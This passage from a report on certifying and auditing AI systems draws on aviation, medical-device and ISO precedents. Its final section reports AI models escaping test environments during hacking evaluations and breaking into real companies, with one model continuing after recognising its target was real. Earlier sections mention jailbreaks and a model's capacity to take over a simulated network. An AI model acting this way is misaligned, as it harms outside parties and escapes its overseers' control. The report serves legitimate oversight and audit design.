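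Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that finds 93 per cent would fall outside the plan. So would a version that looks for tumours, because it would have a new purpose. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

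The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, in what the Act calls a conformity assessment, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider decided on in advance and described in its technical documentation.

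Larkfield could write a plan like this for a narrow product. It might plan to teach the hospital chatbot new drug names every month and promise to keep the chatbot's error rate below 2 per cent. It could hardly do the same for its next base model, because developers often discover what a new model can do only after training it. For example, nobody could have confidently predicted in a change plan that GPT-5.6 Sol would be able to take over the simulated network.

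A company that builds a hiring tool on Larkfield's API is in a worse position, because Larkfield decides when the model changes. The company can plan for those changes only if its contract lets it stay on a fixed version.

### Whether an update stays where the developer promised

Both rules assume that a planned change affects only what the plan describes. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested this with language models. Before training an update, the developer commits to a region of inputs where the model's decisions may change, such as medical questions. Any changed decision outside that region counts as leakage. If *m* is the share of requests inside the region, *a* the share of those whose decisions change, and *b* the leakage rate among the rest, the total share of changed decisions is

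*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

Suppose Larkfield sends 10,000 requests to the old and new models, and 1,000 of them are inside the region where it said decisions would change. The decision changes for 300 of those and for 900 of the other 9,000. In total, 12 per cent of decisions have changed, and the leakage rate is 10 per cent. Only a quarter of the changes are inside the region.

These figures are invented, but they are typical of the experiments' results. With a common method of fine-tuning, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changes from updates for a particular subject or policy fell inside the declared region. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed much of the change outside it. One medical update changed 9.9 per cent of decisions outside its region, yet accuracy there rose by 1.1 points because the improvements slightly outnumbered the new mistakes.

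The researchers remedied this fairly effectively by also rewarding the new model, during training, for making the same decisions as the old one on a range of unlabelled questions. Many of the updates trained this way could be certified as having no more than 5 per cent leakage, using a few hundred to a few thousand requests. Certificates can be combined over several updates, but the leakage adds up too, so four updates at the 5 per cent limit could change the decisions on up to 20 per cent of all requests outside any declared region.

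The method worked on multiple-choice questions and similar decisions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's answers, and the method could not certify any update. A predetermined plan therefore looks feasible for a model that sorts applications into three piles, but nobody has shown how to produce the evidence such a plan would need for a general chatbot.

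### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of reused approval going wrong. US regulators first certified the 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the MAX, which entered service in 2017, it applied to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and the parts those changes affected, met current requirements, but it could keep older approvals for much of the rest. The MAX kept an older style of cockpit alerts that would not have met the requirements for a completely new airliner.

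Pilots' 737 qualifications also carried over to the MAX. Boeing had a financial interest in this because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's 737 pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

The new aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing assessed the hazard of accidental activation based on this version.

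In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The software could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. In October 2018, one of these sensors gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

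The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. A real failure also set off several other alarms, which made it much more confusing for pilots than the simulator test. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents describing the 2016 change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and recommended that regulators judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

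The House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also noted that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules.

The mistake in the MAX case was to keep relying on an assessment of MCAS after the function had become much more powerful. The case isn't evidence against reusing approvals in general. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it still treated the aircraft as a 737, but it required new training and software changes so that MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. A good rule for MCAS would have been the Common Criteria rule that a new claim about what a product does is a major change, no matter how few lines of code it takes.

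The parallel with AI is close when a developer gives an existing model new powers. If Larkfield's auditor approved the chatbot when it could only draft letters, and Larkfield later let it send them, the model and most of the software would be the same. But a mistake that a nurse would have caught in the draft could reach a patient.

### Linking each conclusion to its assumptions

An auditor needs a record of the assumptions behind a conclusion to notice when a change undermines it. A safety case can provide that record. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Developers usually prepare one before a major decision, such as a release.

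In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed keeping a model's safety argument up to date after release. They would write the argument in a form that software can partly check and attach measurable indicators to its claims, two ideas borrowed from the self-driving car industry. When an indicator crosses its limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide what to do. The paper demonstrates this with a template for arguing that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

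For Larkfield, the main claim might be that the chatbot gives amateurs no significant help with hacking. The argument could rest on three assumptions: that Assistant solves fewer than 30 per cent of the hacking tasks, that the filters stop at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and that nobody has published a working jailbreak. If a researcher publishes one, the system flags the third assumption and every conclusion that uses it. The findings about Larkfield's data centre remain valid.

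How serious a change is also depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose Larkfield argues that the chatbot is safe because Assistant is bad at hacking and because the filters work. If either reason is enough on its own, the conclusion can stand while the auditor reviews the loss of the other. If the argument needs both, losing either one is enough to suspend the conclusion.

A trigger should also leave time to act. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs a month to notice a growing risk and reduce it, although the paper calls this figure arbitrary. Suppose experts needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak in March, that time is falling by six hours a month, and the safety case requires at least 20 hours. If Larkfield needs a month to strengthen its filters, the trigger has to be set at 26 hours.

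Software can only flag assumptions that somebody has written down. Boeing's engineers might have listed the 0.6-degree limit, but probably not how pilots would react to several alarms at once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. It proposes reusable templates to make AI safety cases easier to maintain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases about AI alignment have departed significantly from established practice in other industries. A developer therefore can't assume that a method with a good record in nuclear power will work as well for a chatbot.

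### Would strict triggers end every certificate within weeks?

One objection is that frontier developers change their products too often. If every new model ended a certificate, Anthropic's certificates would have lasted an average of 22 days that summer, leaving customers little time to use them.

This is a good argument against a certificate that is valid or invalid as a whole, but a much weaker one against a certificate made up of separate findings. Suppose Larkfield's certificate has 40 findings, 15 of which concern how Assistant behaves. A new version of Assistant would suspend those 15, some of the other 25 would need a short check, and the rest would remain valid.

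Reviews can also be selective. Suppose Larkfield makes 100 changes a year and five of them are material. If every change triggered a review, 95 of the reviews would be unnecessary. If a quick automated check flagged 80 per cent of the material changes and 10 per cent of the others, the auditor would carry out only 13 or 14 reviews, but would miss one material change a year on average. The certificate therefore still needs an end date, and somebody should occasionally review changes that the check did not flag. Some of the evidence can also accumulate across updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a statistical test for whether an update has made a model worse, with records that an outsider can recalculate and combine.

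Strict triggers can discourage repairs, which is a serious drawback. If fixing a jailbreak suspends the certificate, Larkfield has a reason to delay the fix until the next audit. A sensible certificate would let the company make urgent safety fixes immediately and give the auditor a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to review them afterwards. The company would also have to report the problem being fixed, so it couldn't pass off an ordinary product change as an emergency.

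Findings about a model's behaviour would expire within weeks whenever a new version replaced the old one, and they should. A customer who needs continuous cover can stay on the certified version while the auditor tests its successor, but only if the old version remains available for long enough. If the tests take three weeks and the hospital group needs another three to read the results and switch over, Larkfield would have to keep the old version running for at least six weeks after launching the new one. The group would be wise to get that promise in its contract.

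## Certifying the developer instead of each product

If an auditor could certify Larkfield itself, the hospital group would not have to track every new version of the chatbot. The certificate would mean the company trains, tests and releases its models properly, and customers could rely on that certificate for whatever Larkfield released next.

The argument for this has four premises:

1. Sound processes lead to acceptable products.
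2. Auditors can observe the processes that matter.
3. The company follows those processes between audits as well as during them.
4. If a serious defect gets through anyway, it leaves traces that an auditor of the processes would find.

Any of these can fail on its own, and each failure leaves different work to do on the products.

| Premise | How it could fail at Larkfield | Product check that is still necessary |
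|---|---|---|
| Sound processes lead to acceptable products | Staff run every test on the list, but the list has no test for a new kind of attack | Capability, behaviour and safeguard tests of each new version |
| Auditors can observe the processes | Executives agree on a release in private and write the minutes afterwards | An independent re-run of the tests that justified the release |
| The company follows them between audits | A team skips a review because a rival has just launched a model | Surprise tests of the version that customers actually use |
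| Serious defects leave traces | A model behaves well in every recorded test and badly elsewhere | Tests that outsiders design themselves, and monitoring after release |

The first premise can be true on average and still mislead a customer who takes the certificate as a promise about every update. Suppose Larkfield's processes give each update a 98 per cent chance of being acceptable. If the company releases 18 updates a year and their faults are independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable update that year is about 30 per cent.

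### Risks that belong to no single product

The strongest case for focusing on the developer comes from a proposal about regulation, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). It argues that laws on frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Its sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

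Some of the most serious risks, they point out, come from how a developer runs itself rather than from its products' features. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. An auditor could test everything Larkfield sells without finding any of these problems.

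Certifying each product also misses models that a company uses only internally. Suppose Larkfield runs a model only for itself, to trade on the financial markets. There is no product to certify, and the danger depends partly on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the people in charge. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own audit, but the danger depends on whether anyone at the company can connect them.

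They compare AI developers with banks, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. A hosted chatbot is more like the bank's product, since an engineer at Larkfield can loosen a filter while the hospital group is using it.

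The company-level approach also avoids some arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between these disclosures, it would also report any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool. This makes the problem of material changes easier to state, but somebody would still have to decide which decisions were major.

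All this is a good argument for examining the company, but it doesn't justify skipping the products. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some rules to apply to models, as part of a wider regime, and they don't claim that well-run developers always make safe models. They argue that product audits miss important risks. To replace those audits, a developer's certificate would also have to cover the risks they catch.

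### Criticism of the company-level approach

Much of the published criticism concerns which companies a law would cover. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published shortly before the proposal, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) objected that thresholds based on a developer's size can miss small companies with important models, such as China's DeepSeek. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed in its comments on that report that thresholds based on computing power are preferable for now, because they are easier to measure and verify and they track the risk better.

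Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that computing power is a poor guide. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a bill California was then considering. They concede that their own approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies, and they have no very good answer to that. They worry less that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

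Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) makes a later criticism that applies more directly to certificates. Responding to a later post by Ball, it discusses a scheme in which licensed private organisations would verify whether AI systems meet safety goals set by the government. The article objects to governing AI as a single thing, when it consists of layers that call for different measures. A certificate for "Larkfield" could have this fault if it didn't separate the company's security from its models and its products, because a buyer couldn't tell which of them the auditor had found satisfactory.

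Existing laws mix the two approaches. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and proposals up to June 2026, reports that California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used third-party auditors or evaluators. Illinois, by contrast, has approved a bill that requires outside review.

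### The FDA tried to certify software companies

The FDA tested a version of developer certification for medical software in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which it launched in 2017. It did so because the legal framework for medical devices dated from 1976 and was a poor fit for software that companies keep updating. An FDA official said the agency wanted to use what it could learn "about an organization, rather than just about a product", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

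The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines a plan in which the FDA would first appraise the company. It would then decide whether each product needed a review before sale and, if so, carry out a shorter one. Afterwards it would monitor how the product performed in real use.

Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The number was kept below ten because a US agency legally needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies.

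The appraisals covered patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. FDA staff visited companies or met them remotely, and talked to people from software engineering, clinical affairs, customer service and other departments. They also studied the measures the companies used to judge their own work. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), sorts 250 such measures into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the earlier version).

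The FDA distinguished levels of maturity. A company might show only that it followed its written procedures. A more mature one could show that it used its measurements to support the safety of its products, and the most mature could point to a specific occasion when a measurement led to an improvement. At Larkfield, an auditor could ask when a rise in reported jailbreaks last delayed a release.

This is fairly good evidence for the second premise, at least for medical software. The FDA found that the measurements, tracked over time, were more informative than written procedures alone. But the early appraisals had no preset criteria, and their results were not specific enough for regulatory decisions.

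The pilot also shows that an appraisal is hard to convey to others. FDA staff went back to old product applications and tried replacing some of the usual paperwork with a summary of the company's appraisal. A short statement that the company was precertified could work if reviewers didn't have to look any further. A detailed report to study alongside the product could also work. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't taken part in the appraisals. A two-page summary of Larkfield's audit might do the same for the hospital group.

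The FDA concluded that it could use information about a company's development processes for several of that company's devices. But a company appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and those reviews were particularly valuable for high-risk and novel devices. The agency was not ready to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

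The FDA also faced legal obstacles. To stay within existing law, it limited the formal trial to its approval route for new types of device, and the nine companies had few suitable products. Any special requirements the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. It couldn't make participants hand over more information than the law already required. The FDA concluded that the programme was not practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation.

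The pilot therefore did little to test the first premise, the FDA's stated assumption that appropriate development processes, applied consistently and rigorously, result in safe and effective software. It included too few devices to establish whether companies with better appraisals made safer devices. The agency still thought that appraisals could eventually make individual reviews shorter and less frequent, a more modest use of a company certificate than replacing the reviews.

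### PIP and the silicone that nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP's quality system (the procedures meant to ensure that each implant matched the approved design).

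From late 2002, PIP used a different silicone gel from the one in its approved file. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV carried out 13 inspections at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 have had them removed.

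The auditors examined how PIP made and sterilised the implants, how it handled complaints, and its orders for raw materials. They did not have to test the gel. Reading the product's design file more carefully would not have helped, because the file described the approved gel.

In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted that PIP had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors could see these figures in PIP's accounts. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 implants that need 3,000 kilograms of gel in total, but its records show that it bought only 500 kilograms of approved gel. An auditor can work out that at most a sixth of the implants contain the approved gel without opening any of them. In another ruling from the same day, the court referred to a finding that TÜV should have noticed the inconsistencies at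 its audit of 24 to 26 November 2004.

The third premise failed because PIP departed from its approved process for about seven years. The fourth held because the fraud left a trace, but nobody compared the two quantities. The auditors had also noticed large and recurring departures from the quality system in other areas. According to the court, they downplayed these and recommended keeping the certificate, while their relationship with PIP grew closer.

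An auditor could make a similar comparison at Larkfield. Suppose Skerry's bills show 10 million hours of chip use, but Larkfield's records of training, testing and customer service account for only 7 million. The other 3 million might have gone to failed experiments or to a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

Many AI defects would leave no such clue. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, comparing quantities would not have exposed the harmful training data, so someone would still have had to test the resulting model.

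### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the rules at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties, including deciding whether the certificate could remain in force. The court also held that the notified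 body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether they could claim compensation from it.

A certifier could therefore have met its general duties without ever testing a product. Even if the certificate was properly issued, a patient might have learned very little from it about what was in her implant.

National courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. Before the Schmitt judgment, The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a French court had held TÜV liable in 2013, but none of the German courts that had ruled on the question had done so. A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to a court in Paris, which found TÜV partly liable in May 2021. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable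 par la cour d'appel* (2021), TÜV's lawyer objected that this ruling contradicted the Schmitt judgment and a recent decision by the Versailles appeal court.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation applied the rule about warning signs strictly, holding that the gel purchases and the recurring departures from the quality system were enough to justify a surprise visit. The Paris court had decided that TÜV had no duty to make such a visit before September 2006. The higher court rejected that date as contradictory, because the accounts had shown the problem earlier. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings, both from 2024, that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise visits.

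The 2023 judgment also extended the right to seek compensation to patients and distributors outside the EU, even though they had played no part in TÜV's audits. The court reasoned that the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet EU requirements, inspires confidence there too.

EU law now requires more of the certifier. Under the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, notified bodies must carry out a surprise audit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices during it. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products, a comparison nobody made at PIP.

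However, a manufacturer that started cheating the day after a surprise visit might not face another for almost five years. Surprise checks of an AI product could be much more frequent, because the auditor doesn't need to visit a factory. Larkfield's auditor could open an ordinary customer account, run the certified tests on random days, and compare the results with those Larkfield supplied.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certifies

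AI companies can already get a company-level certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The company has to assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year.

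The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also decides which of the standard's 38 suggested controls apply to it, and has to justify leaving any out. The standard has no maximum score on hacking tasks and no minimum refusal rate. Larkfield and Penhale could both be certified even if Penhale accepted ten times as much risk as Larkfield, as long as both had a proper procedure for deciding how much risk to accept and followed it.

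The scope statement defines which part of the company's work the certificate covers. Suppose Larkfield's reads "the management system for the development and operation of the Larkfield API". The certificate would not cover the chatbot, which is the product the hospital group uses. The scope might also leave out the research team that trained Assistant.

Real certificates also differ in this way. Amazon Web Services announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024 and listed four services, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Microsoft obtained certification in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had been certified, which sounds broader than a list of services. A buyer should ask Anthropic for the certificate, because a company's announcement may describe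 the scope loosely.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers use models from several developers, including Anthropic. Certification of Amazon's management system for Bedrock does not mean that Amazon's auditor examined how Anthropic trained Claude, and Anthropic's own certificate does not cover how Amazon runs Bedrock. A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock could collect both certificates and still have no independent test of how Claude behaves with the customer's own tools and prompts.

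A buyer also can't infer from certification that a developer keeps its promises about catastrophic risks. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish security certifications through their trust centres, but found little evidence in December 2025 that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or to whether developers followed their own frontier safety frameworks. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might cover some of the same committees and procedures, but a buyer would need to see the scope and the audit report to know.

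An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still gives the hospital group some reason to think that Larkfield has somebody responsible for AI risks, keeps records and follows up on problems. A serious auditor could build on those records.

### One approval for the company and one for each system

Under the procedure in Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, a notified body assesses the provider's quality system and also examines the technical documentation for each AI system.

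Suppose a company makes one system that recognises faces at airports and another that does so at stadiums. It would go through these steps:

1. The company applies for approval of its quality system and lists both AI systems that the quality system covers.
2. The notified body checks how the company designs, develops and tests its systems, and decides whether the quality system meets the Act's requirements.
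3. The company also applies for an assessment of the airport system's technical documentation, and makes a separate application for the stadium system.
4. The notified body examines the documentation for each. It can get access to the training and test data where necessary, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model and its parameters.
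5. Each system that passes gets its own certificate.
6. The notified body carries out periodic audits of the quality system, and may test the certified systems again as part of them.

The company has to report planned changes to its quality system or to the list of AI systems that the quality system covers. The notified body also has to approve any change to one of those AI systems that could affect its compliance or purpose. A third product therefore benefits from the approved quality system but still needs its own examination.

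This is a sensible way to reuse a company audit, and it fits the FDA's conclusion that a company appraisal should support individual reviews, not replace them. It also reduces the damage if the first premise is false, because a weak product can still fail its own assessment when the company's procedures are sound.

Annex VII gives less protection against a company like PIP. If the airport system's documentation describes one model and the company installs another, examining the documents won't reveal the switch. The notified body would have to test the installed system, which the annex allows but does not always require. The annex also requires periodic audits but, unlike the newer rules for medical devices, not surprise ones.

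Few AI systems will go through this procedure, which is mainly for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. Even providers of those systems can often assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's official technical standards. Providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list, including hiring tools, assess themselves under a different annex. These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well the pairing works. General-purpose models such as Assistant come under separate rules.

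### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has moved some of its safety reporting from single models to the company as a whole. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing the most serious risks from its AI. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, to be published every three to six months. Each report covers several models together. It describes what they can do, how they could cause serious harm and which safeguards are in place, and then assesses the overall risk.

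A report covering several models can include risks that a report on one model would leave out. Larkfield could discuss in it whether an internal research model might tamper with the training of Assistant and Coder, or whether the same small group of employees could disable the safeguards on all three. It would also need to explain each shared safeguard only once.

But the reports have to keep up with the products. At the rate Anthropic launched models in the summer of 2026, even quarterly reports could fall several models behind. Readers need to know which models each report covers, and whether the company has checked that the report's conclusions still hold for any models released since.

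A Risk Report is also not an audit, because the developer writes it about itself. The policy calls for external review only in certain circumstances. In those cases, reviewers would see the report with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. Their assessment could be a valuable check on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but reviewers who only read the report would still depend on Anthropic to choose that evidence. PIP's auditors also had documents to review. A reviewer of a company-level report should be able to pick a few of its claims, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, and test them on the models customers are using that day.

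## Auditing subcontractors that several AI companies share

Even a complete audit of Larkfield would leave out much of the work behind its models, because other companies do it. Larkfield rents computers from Skerry, which also hosts its rival Penhale. Suppose both developers also buy training data from Corran, a fictional labelling firm whose workers write and grade answers for AI models. If each developer sends its own auditor, Corran has to answer the same questions twice. One auditor could examine Corran for both and save a lot of work, but a mistake by that auditor would affect both developers.

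### What AI developers buy from the same suppliers

Cloud companies store the weights and run the models, so a thief inside one might be able to reach several developers' models. Labelling firms see examples of what a developer wants its next model to do. Evaluation firms test unreleased models, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Developers also share a lot of software, much of it written by volunteers.

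Some of this sharing is public. thezvi's *AI #192* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses at third parties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from the inside. METR also has a team at Anthropic, so both companies now get some of their outside scrutiny from the same small nonprofit.

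Suppliers rely on suppliers of their own. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes unauthorised access to a restricted Anthropic model to a chain of breaches at third-party tools. It also repeats an allegation, which it credits to TechCrunch, that attackers breached a tool called LiteLLM because of fake security credentials from one of LiteLLM's own providers. Though unproven, the allegation is a good reason to check that a qualified auditor really did the work behind a supplier's certificate.

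An auditor first needs a list of the suppliers. Software companies often keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and their versions. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now also describe models and datasets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to look for SBOMs, review contracts with data suppliers, and check whether a developer's existing audit reports cover its training environments and data pipelines.

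Researchers may have paid too little attention to suppliers. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements from 74 academic works on whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate and comment on the list. The practitioners supported nearly all of it, but their comments led the researchers to add a requirement about external components and supply-chain dependencies. (Nobody has yet rated the addition.)

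Larkfield's list should include services as well as software, because Corran and outside testing firms supply work instead of code. It should also link each supplier to the audit findings that depend on it. If Corran then reports a breach, Larkfield can quickly look up which findings to review. A regulator with lists from five developers could also see that four of them use Corran, which the developers may not know.

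### When the evaluation firm works for the auditor

An evaluation firm can work for the developer or for the auditor. If Larkfield hires one to test Coder before release, the firm is Larkfield's supplier and its test environment is part of Larkfield's pipeline, so the auditor should examine that environment like any other part.

If the auditor hires the firm, it is the auditor's subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting, or a consortium of auditors, when a single organisation lacks the necessary expertise. The lead auditor should be responsible for the subcontractor's work. Otherwise, Larkfield's customers could get a report in which specialists are responsible for their own chapters but nobody is responsible for the overall conclusion. International standards for financial audits already expect an auditor who signs off a corporate group's accounts to take responsibility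 for other firms' work on its subsidiaries.

A firm that tests a developer's product shouldn't also judge that testing for the auditor. If a firm tested Coder for Larkfield in March and the auditor hired it in April to judge Larkfield's testing, it would be judging its own work.

### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026, four rival developers found that their models had broken into the systems of real companies during hacking tests that were supposed to involve only simulated ones.

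Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three Claude incidents described earlier involved the test environment of Irregular, the firm that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a case in an Irregular test. Meta confirmed one the next day and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN story quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Google disclosed one in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that all four companies had disclosed the same issue.

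The fault was as much in the arrangements between Anthropic and Irregular as in Irregular's computers. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so a connection is not always a mistake. An auditor would have had to compare the instructions with the machines to find the problem, because each might have looked acceptable on its own.

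The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated to April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. It was reviewing 141,006 test runs after an unrelated break-in by OpenAI's models, and found that only six had led to unauthorised access. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Such a rare problem is hard to find by reading transcripts. If it appears in one run in 10,000, a customer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Five customers who each read 1,000 and share their findings have about a 39 per cent chance. But someone could have discovered the connection within seconds by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run.

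Once one customer had found the fault, the others could benefit. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in August the firm declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Google publicly confirmed its case only about six weeks later. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure because they caused no harm. An insurer with a list of each developer's suppliers would have known to ask Google in August.

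The number of separate problems is also unclear. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which a made-up company's name turned out to belong to a real company. But Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved such a name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. He also complained that Irregular had given no dates or criteria that outsiders could use to check its improvements. An independent auditor working for all four developers could check those improvements, and would have reason to test every scenario on those machines.

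Constantin argues that one badly configured environment is a problem with how developers manage suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of their models would be a problem with what the models can do. This is mostly right, but how the models behave also matters. Anthropic's oldest model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Auditing Irregular could prevent the connection, but it could not establish how each model would behave if the connection happened anyway.

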